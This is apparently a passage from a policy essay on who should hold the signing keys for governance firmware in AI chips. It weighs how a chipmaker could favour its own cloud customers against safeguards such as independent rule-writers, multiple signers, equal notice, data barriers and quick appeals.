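A large gap is much easier to find. If Cloud A waits one week and Cloud B waits six, a handful of decisions would reveal the difference. Such an audit would therefore catch clumsy favouritism but miss a chipmaker that kept the gap to a few days. Leaving Cloud B's 50,000 chips idle for four days would still cost it about $13 million at the October transaction price.

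There are two ways to reduce the number of decisions an auditor needs. The first is to adjust for the size and complexity of each application. If that cut the standard deviation to 3 days, nine decisions in each group would be enough. A better way is to set a rule that a single decision can break, such as a requirement to handle applications in the order they arrive. If Cloud A applied after Cloud B but got its answer first, the auditor could see the violation without statistics, and the chipmaker would have to give a reason.

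### Who writes the rules and who signs them

An independent body could write the rules, and the chipmaker would only turn them into code. This would remove most of the chipmaker's opportunity to add named exemptions or skew thresholds. The chipmaker would still write the code for the checks and see the rules early, because it had to implement them. The main objection is that, unless the body hired expensive engineers, it would have to rely on the chipmaker to say what was feasible, as Congress has done with chip tracking.

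Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips, shows how competitors can share this kind of work. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation by the group that hosts the project, describes a technical committee of the four founders (AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) that decides major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. If each founder has one vote, none can impose or block a decision alone. The founders compete with and buy from one another, so each has a reason to read the others' proposals closely. Anyone may contribute or attend meetings, but a small neocloud has no vote, and the four founders might agree on a rule that suits large companies.

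A separate key holder could refuse to sign an update that contained a list of exempt chips. It could also choose the release date, so the chipmaker couldn't set a short deadline and privately warn Cloud A. Apple already does something like this as a customer. It runs some AI features on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has cryptographically approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware and promises to publish every compiled file. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, objects that without reproducible builds, nobody outside Apple can confirm that the machines run the published source.

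Few customers have Apple's engineers or its bargaining power. A separate key holder would need secure facilities and staff on call for urgent repairs. If it couldn't judge the code, it would sign whatever the chipmaker sent. It should at least rebuild each update from source and run the paired tests before signing.

Requiring several signatures would make it harder for one company to introduce a biased update. CHIPS Alliance (2024) proposes in Caliptra's specification that the manufacturer vouch for a device's firmware and the owner authorise each update, with both signatures carrying equal weight. That suits ordinary firmware, but an owner who could veto governance updates would block any that restricted the owner. Customers would therefore have to sign as a group, for example through three of five elected representatives, one of which might be Cloud A.

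The main objection to requiring several signers is delay. Aarne and Petrie warn that agreement takes longer with more signers, and that if each has a veto, the rules will reflect the views of whichever signer tolerates the most risk. Majority voting avoids the veto but lets a majority act together against one member. Aarne and Petrie discuss this danger for states, but it would apply equally to cloud providers.

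*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a way to stop the richest voters from dominating. People contribute a special currency for or against letting an AI agent keep running, and each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units has a support of 36. A similar vote among customers would let five small clouds outvote a large one, but the large cloud could split its contribution among ten subsidiaries. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that each voter is a verified, distinct person, which would be harder to arrange with companies.

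Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a set range might need fewer signatures than changing the whole system. This would speed up routine work, but a size limit is such a number, so a skewed limit could qualify for the easier procedure.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device working, so it would stop only if all of them refused. The chipmaker would gain little by delaying Cloud B's licence if several independent bodies could issue one. However, developers might then all apply to the most lenient body.

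### Equal notice, data barriers and quick appeals

A law or contract could require the chipmaker to give every cloud the same terms and show every cloud a new rule on the same day. This is the most direct remedy for early notice and slow licences, and it would also cover selective enforcement. China's conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox took this approach, as did part of the Federal Trade Commission's order against Intel. For four years, Intel had to give Nvidia an annual list of its planned processors, with the expected launch quarter of each and the version of a standard connection it would use. Intel also had to answer up to one reasonable question each quarter about material changes, and could require Nvidia to keep the list secret.

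Equal notice takes little effort to give, but it is hard to enforce because a leak leaves so little evidence. It also conflicts with security, since announcing a repair before it is ready shows attackers where to look. The chipmaker would need an exception for urgent repairs, and might be tempted to call many things urgent. Long deadlines would help more than a ban on leaks, because they make a head start worth little.

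The chipmaker could bar its sales and investment staff from seeing the data that chips report, so that the data isn't used commercially. The FTC imposed a similar barrier when Broadcom bought Brocade in 2017. Broadcom supplied chips to both Brocade and Cisco, which competed in equipment for data storage networks, so the FTC made Broadcom keep Cisco's confidential information away from the Brocade business. The chipmaker would mainly have to pay for separate staff and computer systems, and would lose some convenience.

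Information can still cross such a barrier because people change jobs and talk to colleagues, and the chief executive oversees both sides. It would be safer for the chip to release only a conclusion, so that the sales staff could not see the data behind it.

An independent monitor could hear complaints about slow licences, unfair penalties and needlessly costly checks. The order against Intel let the FTC appoint technical consultants with full access to Intel's staff, records and facilities. Intel had to pay them, but no more than $2 million over ten years, roughly the cost of employing one engineer for that period.

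The order set no deadline for resolving complaints, and Cloud B would need one. A useful model is British construction law, which lets a builder or client take a payment dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both must obey the decision unless a court or arbitrator later overturns it. If Cloud B appealed on the day the chipmaker published the certification rule, it would have an answer about two months before its chips stopped. The monitor could then extend the certification deadline by three weeks and save Cloud B the whole $69 million.

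The monitor's ruling would be useless if the chips stopped working anyway, so the monitor would need either a key for signing temporary licences or the power to order a key holder to sign them. A monitor in a hurry could let a dangerous training run go ahead, but limiting temporary licences to work the cloud provider was already allowed to do would reduce that risk.

### Selling the affiliates, or not enforcing at all

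If the chipmaker sold its clouds, models and shares in customers, it would no longer profit from favoring them. AT&T made a similar separation in 1984, when it settled an antitrust case by giving up the local telephone companies whose lines its long-distance competitors needed. The settlement also barred the local companies from selling long-distance service or making equipment, so that they would not again have a motive to favor their own businesses over competitors.

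If chip vendors had to sell their affiliates, small clouds would lose an investor that helps them compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Google would have to separate its chips from its cloud and its Gemini models. Nvidia would also have to give up its revenue shares and guarantees. Even then, it could want to punish customers who bought other companies' chips.

The remaining option is for chips to verify and never enforce. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which only takes readings, is a simple example. Under this design, the vendor would have no operating licence to delay, and no update could stop a chip. Updates could also be voluntary, so if Cloud B suspected an update was biased, it could keep running the old version while it complained.

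Verification alone may be enough for some purposes. Aarne and Petrie argue that a treaty based on it could be more stable than one based on enforcement, because a state that caught another cheating could drop its own restrictions at once, leaving the cheat less time to build a lead. But a chip that only verifies can't stop a dangerous training run, and the chipmaker could still make it hard for Cloud B to obtain a clean statement.

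Selling the affiliates would weaken one motive for all seven routes, so it does not appear in the table.

| Route | Safeguards that would help most | Safeguards that would help somewhat | Best way to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named exemptions | Separate key holder; several signers | Independent rule-writer | Reproducible builds, a public log and identity tests |
| Skewed thresholds | Independent rule-writer | Several signers; appeals | Tests that vary the cluster's design |
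| Costlier checks | None is strong | Several signers; appeals | Speed tests on real machines |
| Early notice | Equal notice with long deadlines | Separate key holder that sets the dates | Messages or witnesses |
| Slow licences | Verification only; a choice of licensing bodies | Equal terms; appeals | A dated log of applications |
| Commercial use of data | Chips that release only conclusions | A data barrier | Records of who opened the data |
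| Selective enforcement | Appeals | Equal terms; verification only | Comparison of similar breaches |

Costlier checks look like the hardest route to close, because whoever knows the hardware best has to write them.

### The case for leaving the keys with the chipmaker

The chipmaker understands its own hardware better than anyone else, and most of the design is secret. Petrie and Aarne expect that outsiders would need substantial help from chip designers to change the firmware at all. A committee that altered a check without that help could crash thousands of machines.

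Security flaws also need quick repairs. NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, an open design from several of the industry's most capable companies, so governance firmware will surely have flaws too. Caliptra's developers fixed the vulnerabilities before the findings became public. If every repair needed signatures from five organisations, more people would know about each flaw and attackers would have longer to use it.

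A chipmaker could also reasonably refuse to accept liability for code it doesn't control. If a faulty update stopped Cloud B's chips, Cloud B would demand compensation from the company that sold them, even if a committee had insisted on the change.

These are good arguments for letting the chipmaker write code and make urgent repairs, but much weaker ones for letting it choose thresholds, issue licences or decide on penalties, because those tasks don't require secret knowledge of the hardware. Fast updates can also cause harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines sued it over the disruption.

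A reasonable compromise would let the chipmaker sign an urgent repair alone, but the repair would expire after 30 days unless the other signers approved it. The chipmaker would put the repair's hash in the public log immediately and publish the code once customers had installed it. It could still favour Cloud A for a month, but it would leave a permanent record of doing so.

### If a government held the keys

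A government has less reason than a chipmaker to favour Cloud A for profit, but it has political reasons to favour or punish companies. Aarne and Petrie point out that requiring a government licence for each device would give the government much more power over individual users, which it could abuse. It could, for instance, delay licences for a cloud that hosted its critics, or issue them faster to companies that built data centres in marginal constituencies.

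Foreign customers would have more to fear, because a key held by the US government alone would give Washington power over all of them. Some would probably turn to Chinese chips. Aarne and Petrie propose to limit the danger by requiring several states' approval, writing protections into national law, and keeping enforcement off personal devices.

Governments can have commercial interests too. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, which makes AI chips. If the government held the policy keys for Nvidia's and AMD's chips, it would be signing rules for the competitors of a company it partly owned.

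Cloud B might still be better off if a government held the keys, because it could ask a court to review an unfair decision or complain to its elected representatives. But court cases are slow, and judges often defer to officials on national security. Splitting the jobs seems safer than giving them all to the government or the chipmaker. A government could decide what the rules should achieve, the chipmaker could write the code, and a separate key holder could check that the code did what the government had asked and nothing more.

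### The ordinary firmware key

Even if someone else held the policy key, the chipmaker would normally keep the key that signs the chip's other firmware, which manages things like memory, power and networking. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* quotes a Google engineer, Ron Minnich: "If you don't own your firmware, your firmware owns you".

Suppose a regulator signs the governance rules, and the chipmaker then releases a routine networking update that slows clusters using other companies' network cards by 4 per cent. No rule has changed, and the regulator may never hear about the update. The slowdown would cost Cloud B about $48 million a year.

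Removing the manufacturer's control is hard, even in designs meant to give control to owners. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* announced that OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Google says that a new owner can take control of its own update schedule without needing joint signatures. But according to OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the chip's creator still signs an early part of the start-up code. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, a design for Caliptra, includes a master key that lets the manufacturer override the owner in a catastrophic failure, and calls it the "highest privilege key in the system". The Open Compute Project likewise describes the owner's approval as an extra layer on top of the manufacturer's.

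Manufacturers have good reason to keep such a key, because someone has to recover a device when its owner loses the keys. Nvidia has kept more control than that. It helped found Caliptra but still offers its own proprietary secure boot for each chip family, according to ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks*.

Building the guarantee processor separately, perhaps into another company's network card, would help because the processor would not have to rely on the chip's internal workings. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote, though they warn that one compromised processor might then be able to sabotage the chip. They think the proposal could remain viable if such duplication raised overhead from 5 to 10 per cent.

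A separate guarantee processor would protect the rules, but the chipmaker could still slow the chip itself. Detecting that would require the chipmaker to put its ordinary firmware in the public log too, and an independent tester to measure the speed of each release on several cluster designs. Cloud B would also want the right to refuse a release that failed, but refusing might leave its chips with a security flaw that only the chipmaker could fix.
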